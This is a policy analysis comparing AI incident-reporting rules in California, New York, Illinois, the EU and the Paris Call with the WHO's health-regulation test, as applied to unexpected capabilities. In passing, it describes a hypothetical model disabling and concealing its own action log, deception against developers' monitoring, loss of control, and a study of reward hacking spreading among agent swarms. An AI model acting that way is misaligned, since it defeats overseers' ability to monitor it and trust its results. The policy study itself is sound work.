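SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. The text, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws, gives four kinds of incident:

1. unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
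3. loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury
4. a model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than US$1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

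Neither of the two hypothetical surprises would count as a critical safety incident, because the first three kinds of incident require actual harm and the fourth requires deception. Even the theft of a model's weights is reportable only if someone is hurt as a result.

Other parts of the law do cover the nerve agent ability. Developers with annual revenue above US$500 million must assess catastrophic risks and publish a summary before or when they release a new or substantially modified model. They must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. But a developer that discovers the ability two months after release does not have to tell anyone immediately. It could stay silent, although the law bars materially false statements about the risk, so it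 could not keep telling the public that the model was unable to help.

The law does not cover a model's ability to identify who wrote an anonymous text. A risk counts as catastrophic only if the model has done one of three listed things. Unmasking a dissident is not one of them, so it could not qualify however many people it endangered.

The word "foreseeable" probably excludes fewer surprises than it seems to. A risk can be foreseeable even if a particular developer failed to foresee it, and once a developer has found an ability, the harm that could follow is easier to foresee. The requirement of harm and the list of three things a model must have done are more serious obstacles to reporting.

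Only the fourth kind of incident can cover unexpected behaviour before anyone is hurt. Suppose a model doing routine programming for its developer switches off the log of its own actions and conceals this. The developer would have to report the behaviour if it showed a materially greater catastrophic risk, unless it appeared in "an evaluation designed to elicit" it. This exception spares companies from filing a report each time a safety test works as intended, which might otherwise discourage testing. But the earliest evidence of a model's ability to deceive may therefore never reach the state through an incident report.

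SB 53's findings suggest that the legislature wanted more than this. They state that timely reporting lets the government respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public, but no operative clause in SB 53 makes the emergence of a capability a reportable incident. The statement of purpose in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has almost the same wording as California's finding, and the act uses the same four kinds of incident. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a law firm's comparison, finds the act's definition of catastrophic risk identical to California's.

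There is a reasonable case for the narrow wording, because developers face penalties for missed reports. In New York, these reach US$1 million for a first violation and US$3 million for later ones, according to PolicyRisk. A company needs to know what it can be fined for, and officials need to be able to show that it broke the rule. Narrow wording makes both easier, as the old disease list did.

### Deadlines and recipients in the three states

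California allows 15 days to report an incident after its discovery. New York allows 72 hours, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists as one of the act's marked differences from California's law. Illinois also allows 72 hours under SB 315. Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)* records that the governor signed the bill on 6 July 2026.

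All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In California and Illinois, that report goes to an appropriate authority, such as the police. The shorter deadline applies only to events that meet the definition of a critical safety incident, so it does not cover a dangerous ability that has not yet caused harm.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies California's four kinds of incident but is more precise about when the 72-hour reporting period starts, which is when a developer learns enough "to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. The IHR have no comparable starting point for their 48-hour assessment. Illinois reports go to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general, while New York reports go to a new office in the Department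 of Financial Services. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the office has opened registration for large developers and that New York's attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit on 17 November.

A first report in California need only give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. A developer that learns more "may" file an amended report, whereas the IHR require a country to keep sending information after it notifies WHO.

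Members of the public can report incidents in all three states. An outside researcher who discovered the nerve agent ability could write to California's Office of Emergency Services, but the office is only required to review reports from developers. Those reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The public will see anonymised totals once a year, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

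The three laws also differ in how their triggers might change. California's Department of Technology must consider every year whether the definitions of frontier model and frontier developer, which determine who must report, are out of date. The law does not require it to review the definition of a critical safety incident, which determines what they must report. In Illinois, the emergency agency's annual report can recommend changes to any part of the act. New York's office can make rules and add some reporting duties, such as follow-ups after an incident, according to PolicyRisk. It is unclear whether the office could use that power to require reports of unexpected abilities.

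### Capabilities that developers track

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how they manage catastrophic risks. The framework must explain how the developer defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities "that could pose a catastrophic risk", but each developer chooses its own thresholds.

Leading developers were already publishing such documents, and their lists overlap heavily. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) tracks three categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (revised September 2025) covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, the automation of AI research, and models that might undermine human control. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) set thresholds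 for the same four kinds of weapons and for AI research, and kept cyber operations under observation.

The differences between the lists show how much depends on each company's judgement. OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories in April 2025, and Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own list five months later. OpenAI also requires a risk to be measurable before it tracks the capability behind it. That is sensible for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, but there is no ready-made measure for an ability nobody expected. None of the three lists would obviously include identifying anonymous authors.

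Two of these documents included plans to tell governments about a capability before it caused harm. Anthropic promised to notify a US government body if a model needed stronger protection than its basic safety standard. Google DeepMind said it aimed to share information with the authorities if a model reached one of its critical levels and posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

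SB 53 may make such promises legally binding, because a large developer must "implement" and "comply with" the framework it publishes. A firm promise to notify the government would then bind the company until it removed the promise from the framework, which it could do if it published the new version and a justification within 30 days. Illinois will impose the same duties from 2028 and add a yearly independent audit. The audit covers the act's section on frameworks, not its section on incident reports, though the auditor would see how the company says it identifies incidents.

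### The European Union

The EU AI Act also ties its main reporting duty to harm, but covers more kinds of harm. Article 3 defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. One death is enough, whereas California's definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

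Article 55 applies to the developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. They must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities. The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets specific deadlines. A developer that has signed the voluntary code has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other harms. Article 73 sets separate deadlines for systems that the act classes as high-risk, such as some used in medicine or recruitment.

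If somebody used the authorship ability to unmask a whistleblower, that might well breach European privacy law and count as a serious incident. The definition of a serious incident doesn't cover the ability itself before such misuse happens.

Article 52 of the act does contain a duty triggered by capability. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or of knowing that it will. The act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The notification places the model in a legal category but doesn't warn of any particular ability, and the developer does not have to notify the Commission again if the model later shows an unexpected ability.

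The Code of Practice comes closer. Signatories give the AI Office a report on each model's risks before release. They must update it if they have reasonable grounds to believe that their case for the model's safety no longer holds, for example because the model's capabilities have changed materially. Every signatory must assess four risks (weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation) and look for others. The nerve agent ability would almost certainly require an update. The authorship ability might, if the developer judged the threat to fundamental rights large enough. The fixed deadlines for serious incidents do not apply to that judgement.

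Article 90 of the EU AI Act lets a panel of independent scientists alert the AI Office when it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU. This is as open-ended as anything in the IHR, but it doesn't require the developer to report anything, so the scientists would have to learn of the risk some other way.

### The Paris Call

Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), a declaration signed by a group of governments and companies on 9 November 2026, has the broadest reporting trigger of any of these texts. According to the full version, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories see value in promptly telling each other about serious incidents involving cybersecurity or the control of AI, and about "other material precursor signals of serious harm". Both invented surprises could qualify, because a precursor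 signal comes before the harm.

The declaration does not require signatories to share information. They only "recognize the value" of doing so, and the text sets no deadline and names no office to receive reports. It mentions "real-time monitoring of emergent capabilities" only as a task for companies' internal governance. Developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, but again without a date or a recipient. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the call lacks teeth, and on reporting, the text supports that view.

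The table sorts the triggers in all these rules.

| Rule | Named harms or behaviour | Capability thresholds | Open-ended clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Four kinds of incident, three of which require harm | Developer sets its own; summaries at release and, for internal use, usually every three months | None for incidents; emerging capabilities appear only in the findings |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same four | Developer sets its own; summaries at release | None for incidents; a state office can add some reporting duties |
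| Illinois, SB 315 | The same four | As in California, with frameworks from 2028 | None for incidents |
| EU AI Act | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disrupted infrastructure, breach of fundamental rights | "High-impact capabilities", within two weeks | Scientists' alerts, with no duty on developers |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Serious incidents, within 2 to 15 days | Report on each model, updated after material changes | Developers must look for systemic risks beyond the four named |
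| Paris Call (not binding) | "Serious cyber and AI control incidents" | General commitment to disclose capabilities | "Other material precursor signals of serious harm" |

The binding rules with short reporting deadlines are triggered almost entirely by harm. The clauses broad enough to cover an unfamiliar ability are either voluntary or let the developer decide whether to report.

### Notification between governments

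The IHR require governments to notify an international organisation, whereas the AI rules mostly require companies to notify a government, which usually does not have to share the report. California officials "may" send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, but must first weigh the risks to trade secrets and security. Illinois has nearly the same clause. Neither law requires officials to tell another US state, another country or an international body, even if the model is used worldwide.

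*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that US states exchange confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. New York could then warn California securely, but New York would not have to.

The EU is the exception because Article 73 requires national authorities to notify the Commission immediately of any serious incident involving a high-risk system. As under the IHR, states must report to a body above them, but this duty covers only the EU's 27 members and only events that have already done harm.

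The Paris Call envisages sharing "between governments", but its signatories agreed only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The list of signatories changed after the ceremony. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) named six governments and ten companies on the day of the ceremony. A day later, the Dutch government's page added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but left out the Japanese developer Sakana AI, for a total of nine governments and nine companies. Neither list includes the United States or China.

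Britain wants to go further during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), published on 30 November, sets out Prime Minister Andy Burnham's plan for a "Manchester Compact" on AI. One of its four aims is for governments and the public to hear about the risks, with developers "open about what they know and quick to report incidents". The announcement does not define an incident, set a deadline or specify whether one government would have to notify another.

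The compact is still a proposal. Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, is due to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek this agreement before introducing its own AI law. The government is also taking a cybersecurity bill through Parliament that would require essential services, including data centres, to report serious attacks within 24 hours. If a model's unexpected ability led to such an attack on a hospital or power company, the bill would require the hospital or company to report it.

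## Applying an open-ended test to unexpected AI capabilities

Researchers have proposed ways to fill the gap these rules leave, and one proposal borrows directly from the IHR. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response. Its flowchart has three possible results: escalate the incident to other countries, share information as an alert, or discard the incident.

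One of the eight criteria works like the always-notifiable list. It requires immediate escalation of three kinds of incident, even if nobody has been hurt yet: a model's help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the theft of a model's weights, and a developer's loss of control over a model. Gomez and colleagues think an automatic trigger is justified when there is little time to act, inaction is likely to lead to severe and irreversible harm, and no single organisation can see both the danger and the damage.

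They depart from Annex 2 in two respects. They discard incidents in which AI played no known part, such as an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin, whereas under Annex 2 an unknown cause counts in favour of notification. They also considered and rejected novelty as a criterion, because novelty alone does not justify escalation. But no single criterion is enough under Annex 2's two-of-four rule either, so this is a weak reason to leave novelty out of a test built like Annex 2.

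Gomez and colleagues then ran ten incidents through the flowchart. It escalated five, produced alerts for two and discarded three. They judged the cases themselves, without a separate panel to decide the right answers, so these results do not measure accuracy. They note that a safety test may reveal a danger before release, but their framework covers escalation only once the danger appears in use.

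Two older proposals would apply sooner. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) would give developers 24 hours to notify a government agency of incidents, including near misses. Developers and the agency would each name a contact point, much like a National Focal Point. The proposal cites the US rule that a laboratory must tell the National Institutes of Health within 24 hours if an organism escapes containment, even if nobody has fallen ill.

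*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposes that developers report not incidents but dual-use abilities, which can serve both useful and harmful purposes. It also suggests that governments consider developers' projections of what their planned models will be able to do.

### Translating the four criteria

No published proposal appears to adapt the four Annex 2 criteria to AI one by one, so the adaptation below is new analysis. Nobody has tested it on officials.

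| Annex 2 criterion | Question for an AI capability |
|---|---|
| Serious public health impact | Could somebody use the ability to harm many people in a way that was not possible before? |
| Unusual or unexpected | Did the ability exceed a forecast recorded beforehand, or fall outside everything forecast? |
| Risk of international spread | Could others copy the ability soon? |
| Risk of travel or trade restrictions | Would other governments restrict the model, or change their own systems, if they knew? |

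**Seriousness** has to include possible harm, as it does in Annex 2, because a capability does no harm until someone uses it. Because a capable model could contribute to almost any crime, the developer should have to describe who could now do what, and to whom. Annex 2 also treats a country's need for outside help as a sign of seriousness. The AI equivalent is a developer's inability to judge a finding alone, for instance because only an intelligence agency knows which systems the capability would affect.

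Judging **unexpectedness** requires a forecast written in advance. Otherwise, a developer that does not want to report an ability can always claim to have expected it. Even honest people would disagree about what was expected, as they did about past outbreaks. Before testing a new model, a developer could record the range of scores it expects on each task. A score above that range would meet the criterion, as would an ability that none of the tasks covered. Because a developer could set its ranges so wide that no score would exceed them, an independent body would need to keep its own forecasts.

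**Spread** is the easiest of the four to measure. A capability usually spreads when competitors catch up, though users abroad can also reach a released model at once and thieves can steal an unreleased one. Researchers estimate how long catching up takes by comparing the best closed models, which users reach only through the developer's service, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. For general capability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months.

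These comparisons use released models, so competitors may need longer to match a capability that a developer has found internally. But they may need less time to match one narrow ability, because a competitor that knows the ability is possible can work on it directly.

If the possibility that others copy an ability within a year counts as a significant risk, nearly every new ability meets the criterion, and meeting any one of the other three criteria is then enough for notification. Seven of the eight possible combinations of answers to those three would lead to notification. A narrower question would be whether others could copy the ability before people can defend against it. Developers can often fix a software flaw in weeks, but replacing the encryption in a country's computers takes years.

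**Trade restrictions** have only a partial counterpart in AI. Governments can block a model's release, ban its use or control its export. Under the IHR, however, countries often face restrictions for reporting an event, and WHO can advise against excessive ones. No international body has that role for AI, and a government that keeps a dangerous model off the market may be using the notification as intended. A company would also have to predict in writing that others will ban its product. Dropping the criterion might make little difference, since all twelve American events that had to meet the Annex 2 criteria would have qualified without it.

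### Three events from 2026

The table applies the translated criteria, with the two-of-four rule, to three findings from late 2026.

| Event | Serious | Unexpected | Spread | Restrictions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses in encryption | Yes | Probably | Yes | Probably | Notify |
| Cheating among AI agents | Disputable | Disputable | Yes | No | Notify if either disputed answer is yes |
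| Matrix multiplication | No | Yes | Yes | No | Notify |

### Weaknesses in encryption

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses do not affect post-quantum cryptography, a newer kind of encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government before publishing the statement.

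The finding is serious because so much depends on encryption, even if nobody can exploit the weaknesses today. It also meets the criterion on spread. Two laboratories reached it independently, which suggests that a third could, and defenders need more time to replace their encryption than competitors need to reproduce the finding. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish replacing their own encryption in the first half of 2027. Britain's deadline for its highest-priority systems is the end of 2030, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. Two criteria are enough, so the rule would require notification.

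It is less clear whether the finding was unexpected. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies told the government that progress on the relevant mathematics had been much faster than expected. But in July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had already described AI-found attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Those attacks affected no system in use. A reader of that paper might have expected more attacks, but perhaps not on systems in use within months. A forecast recorded before the finding would have shown whether it was expected.

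Other governments learned of the finding at different times. Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre heard of it from its US partner through classified channels. Most governments presumably heard on 2 December, when US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography "currently in use" (quoted in Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). The private talks had begun in the summer, so under a notification duty like the IHR's, other governments might have learned months earlier. Outsiders cannot work out the exact delay because the companies are withholding the dates of their discoveries.

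Such a duty could also have helped attackers. Codebreakers who hear of a weakness know there is something to find, whereas news of an outbreak does not make a virus more contagious. According to *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026), US intelligence officials feared that China would steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. Publishing a fix can also show attackers how to exploit the flaw. Epoch AI reported in October that the model GLM 5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update.

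A notice can leave out the method of attack. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive US government networks, which it protects, to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It could do this without describing the weaknesses in the old encryption because a replacement already existed. Where no defence exists, a notice without details gives other governments little to act on, while a detailed one could help its readers carry out an attack. Confidentiality is also harder to keep than under the IHR, because a body open to all states would include the rivals that the notifying government fears.

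Leaving out details also causes problems. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that seemingly mixed messages left even cybersecurity experts struggling to judge the threat. Two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic had published a separate, theoretical attack on the post-quantum standards, and British officials had to explain that the two findings were unrelated. Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged while investors tried to work out what the warnings meant.

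The US government depended on the companies to tell it. Gomez and colleagues use the term "detection asymmetry" for this problem, in which developers are usually the only ones who can see a danger early but have the least incentive to report it. A duty that bound only governments would not require developers to tell their government, and the IHR left a similar gap when a Chinese city kept quiet about contaminated milk. Developers would need their own reporting deadline, starting when they discover the ability.

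A government can also test models itself. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes the NSA's key role in a voluntary US testing programme. VandeHei reports that its reviews of unreleased models go further than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. Testing makes a government less dependent on what companies choose to report, but its testers can also miss abilities they did not think to look for. An intelligence agency may have its own reasons to keep a weakness secret from other countries.

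### Cheating among AI agents

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks in many steps, often by using other software. Sumer Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (November 2026) describes 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means cheating to get a good score without doing the task properly. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

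How serious this is depends on what the agents are doing. One agent that fakes a test result in a minor program does little damage, but thousands that copy each other's shortcuts while writing hospital software could do a lot. An official would have to predict that harm from experiments in which it did not occur.

Experts had expected something like Vaid's result, but perhaps not a figure as high as 94%. Anthropic wrote in August that agents were susceptible to reward hacking and that much about their behaviour was still unknown. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, concluded from three incidents that the safety of individual agents often does not carry over to groups. Vaid preregistered the experiments, recording the plan in advance. If developers had also recorded how much cheating they expected, an official could have compared their estimates with the result.

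The criterion on spread is met if other organisations could soon have the same problem. Here they could, because the behaviour appeared in all kinds of groups built from current frontier models, and others can build such groups too. Cheating also spreads from one agent to another, which an official could easily mistake for the kind of spread that counts. There is then one clear yes, so notification depends on whether the official also answers yes to either of the two disputed questions, as it did with the lead in the turmeric.

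It is also unclear who should notify. The finding concerns six models from more than one company, so each developer could leave it to the others, as the governments connected with the cruise ship might have done. Because the study was public, a notification would have revealed nothing new, but it would have obliged some authority to assess the result.

### A result about matrix multiplication

A matrix is a table of numbers, and much of the work of training an AI model is multiplying matrices. The method taught in schools takes about *n*³ steps to multiply two *n*-by-*n* matrices. Over decades, mathematicians lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Andreas Maier, November 2026) reports that OpenAI published a faster method in October 2026 that lowered the exponent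 to 9/4, or about *n*^2.25 steps for very large matrices. It also reports that in November OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that no method can have a lower exponent.

The result is unexpected, since it contradicts what many researchers believed. It is also easy to copy, since outside researchers have already proved for themselves that the October method works. Under a two-of-four rule, these two answers are enough to require notification, although nobody has shown how the theorem could help anyone cause serious harm. Cheaper computing might eventually help people with bad intentions, but so might a faster chip. The same rule would require a company to notify the authorities of any surprising theorem it published with a proof.

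The narrower question about spread would avoid this false alarm, because there is nothing to defend against. But it does so by adding harm to the spread criterion, which nearly makes seriousness compulsory. A rule could do that openly by requiring seriousness and at least one other criterion. Seven of the 16 combinations of answers would then lead to notification, instead of 11.

That rule would still cover the weaknesses in encryption. But it would make every decision depend on seriousness, the criterion on which the investigator and the experts agreed least about past outbreaks. The potential harm of an unfamiliar ability may also be the last thing anyone understands about it. The middle result in Gomez and colleagues' flowchart suggests a milder remedy. An ability that is surprising and easy to copy, but apparently harmless, could go into a register without an urgent notice.

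Whether false alarms would overwhelm the recipient depends on how many there are and how quickly staff can dismiss them. In an average month, WHO detects about 1,000 relevant signals, picks out 40 for its emergency programme, identifies 35 new events and carries out five rapid risk assessments. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* expected most significant new abilities to come from five to ten companies, each running evaluations about once a quarter, which would mean 20 to 40 rounds of evaluation a year. Even if each round produced ten notices, the recipient would get 200 to 400 a year, fewer than the roughly 420 new events WHO identifies annually.

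The estimate of five to ten companies dates from 2024 and leaves out users and independent researchers, who could add many more notices. Most notices would be false alarms, because dangerous surprises are rare. The recipient could probably cope with false alarms more easily than a company could if its product launch had to wait while officials investigated.

### Whether a list of capabilities goes out of date

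WHO warned that disease lists soon become obsolete, and forecasts of AI progress suggest that lists of AI capabilities would too. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) checks 18 months of these forecasts against the results. The public and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it. Todd himself had predicted that AI models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September.

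These errors concern when AI would reach a level that somebody had already thought to measure. A list that names advanced mathematics does not become obsolete because models master it early. But a threshold that only an exceptional model meets in January may apply to every new model by autumn, which can make it less useful. Fast progress is therefore a good reason to review thresholds often, but it is weak evidence that lists leave out whole kinds of danger.

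The companies' disagreement over whether to track persuasion and manipulation is better evidence for that. The weaknesses in encryption were the most important of the three findings, but a list that named cybersecurity could have covered them, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were all tracking cybersecurity in 2025.

Todd's results also complicate the open-ended test. If most forecasters are too cautious, ordinary progress will keep exceeding their forecasts and count as unexpected. Since almost every ability also spreads within a year, the rule would then require notification of nearly every advance. Whether a result counts as unexpected also depends on whose forecast is used. Todd judges that company leaders were slightly too optimistic, so a result could surprise the authorities but not its developer.

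### The case for a list or threshold

A list tells a company clearly when it must report, and can do so before any harm occurs. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would at first have access to its most powerful cybersecurity abilities (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). Nobody had to argue about whether the ability was unusual or how soon others might copy it. In much the same way, a list led the United States to notify WHO of two mild cases of influenza in 2009.

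Thresholds can also cover abilities that do not exist yet. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) explains that the EU Code of Practice requires companies to define tiers of capability, including at least one that no current model has reached. A list also need not produce many false alarms. One limited to weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control would have included the weaknesses in encryption and left out the matrix theorem.

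This case is strongest for dangers that experts can already describe and measure. It is weaker if each company sets its own thresholds, because a company can then choose levels it does not expect to reach soon.

### The case for an open test

An open-ended test can cover an ability that nobody thought to list. A model that identifies anonymous authors could endanger dissidents in many countries, and competitors could probably build a similar one within months. This ability would meet the criteria on seriousness and spread without appearing in any company's framework. SARS and the outbreak in Wuhan would have qualified under Annex 2 in the same way, before anyone had named either virus.

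The obvious objection is that a company free to interpret the criteria can find reasons not to report. Reluctant ministries can do this under Annex 2, and AI companies also have strong motives to do it. When Astra reached its threshold, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public while assuring governments that their models were safe. An executive in that position could decide that an ability was neither serious nor unexpected, and outsiders would never learn that the question had come up.

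In the encryption case, the companies came forward although the American laws on incidents would not have required them to. That is some evidence against the objection, but only disclosures become public, so nobody knows how often these or other companies have kept quiet. The weaknesses were also in other people's systems, and a company may be less willing to report a fault in its own product.

Several measures would make it harder for companies to stay silent about an unexpected ability. Companies could be required to record their answers to the four questions even when they decide not to notify, so that an inspector could check them later. Employees and outside researchers could report directly, just as the press and other governments can report to WHO. Under the Code of Practice, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and this principle could extend to reports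 of abilities. None of these measures would help with an ability that the company had not noticed.

### The case for a combination

The IHR combine a short list with an open test, and an AI version could do the same. A few abilities, such as giving expert help with a nerve agent, would require notification within a fixed time. Everything else would go through the four questions. A developer with a doubtful case could consult the authorities without formally notifying them. Similarly, the UK government's protocol for its focal point encourages discussion with WHO of important events that the IHR do not oblige Britain to notify.

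Some dangers would need a third channel because they never produce a distinct event. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, show signs of risk for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A rule that applied whenever such harm was present would always apply. Gomez and colleagues propose that companies measure the harm continuously and report abnormal changes, as banks do with losses from fraud. Like antimicrobial resistance, abilities that improve a little with every model produce no distinct event, so regular reporting would suit them too.

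The drawbacks of the combination are that companies would have to learn several procedures and might come to treat the short list as their whole duty. The notification records are somewhat reassuring on the second point. Half of the American events that WHO posted involved no always-notifiable disease, so the list did not displace the open test there. But those notifications came from a government that has strong laboratories and doesn't answer to shareholders, so companies may behave differently.
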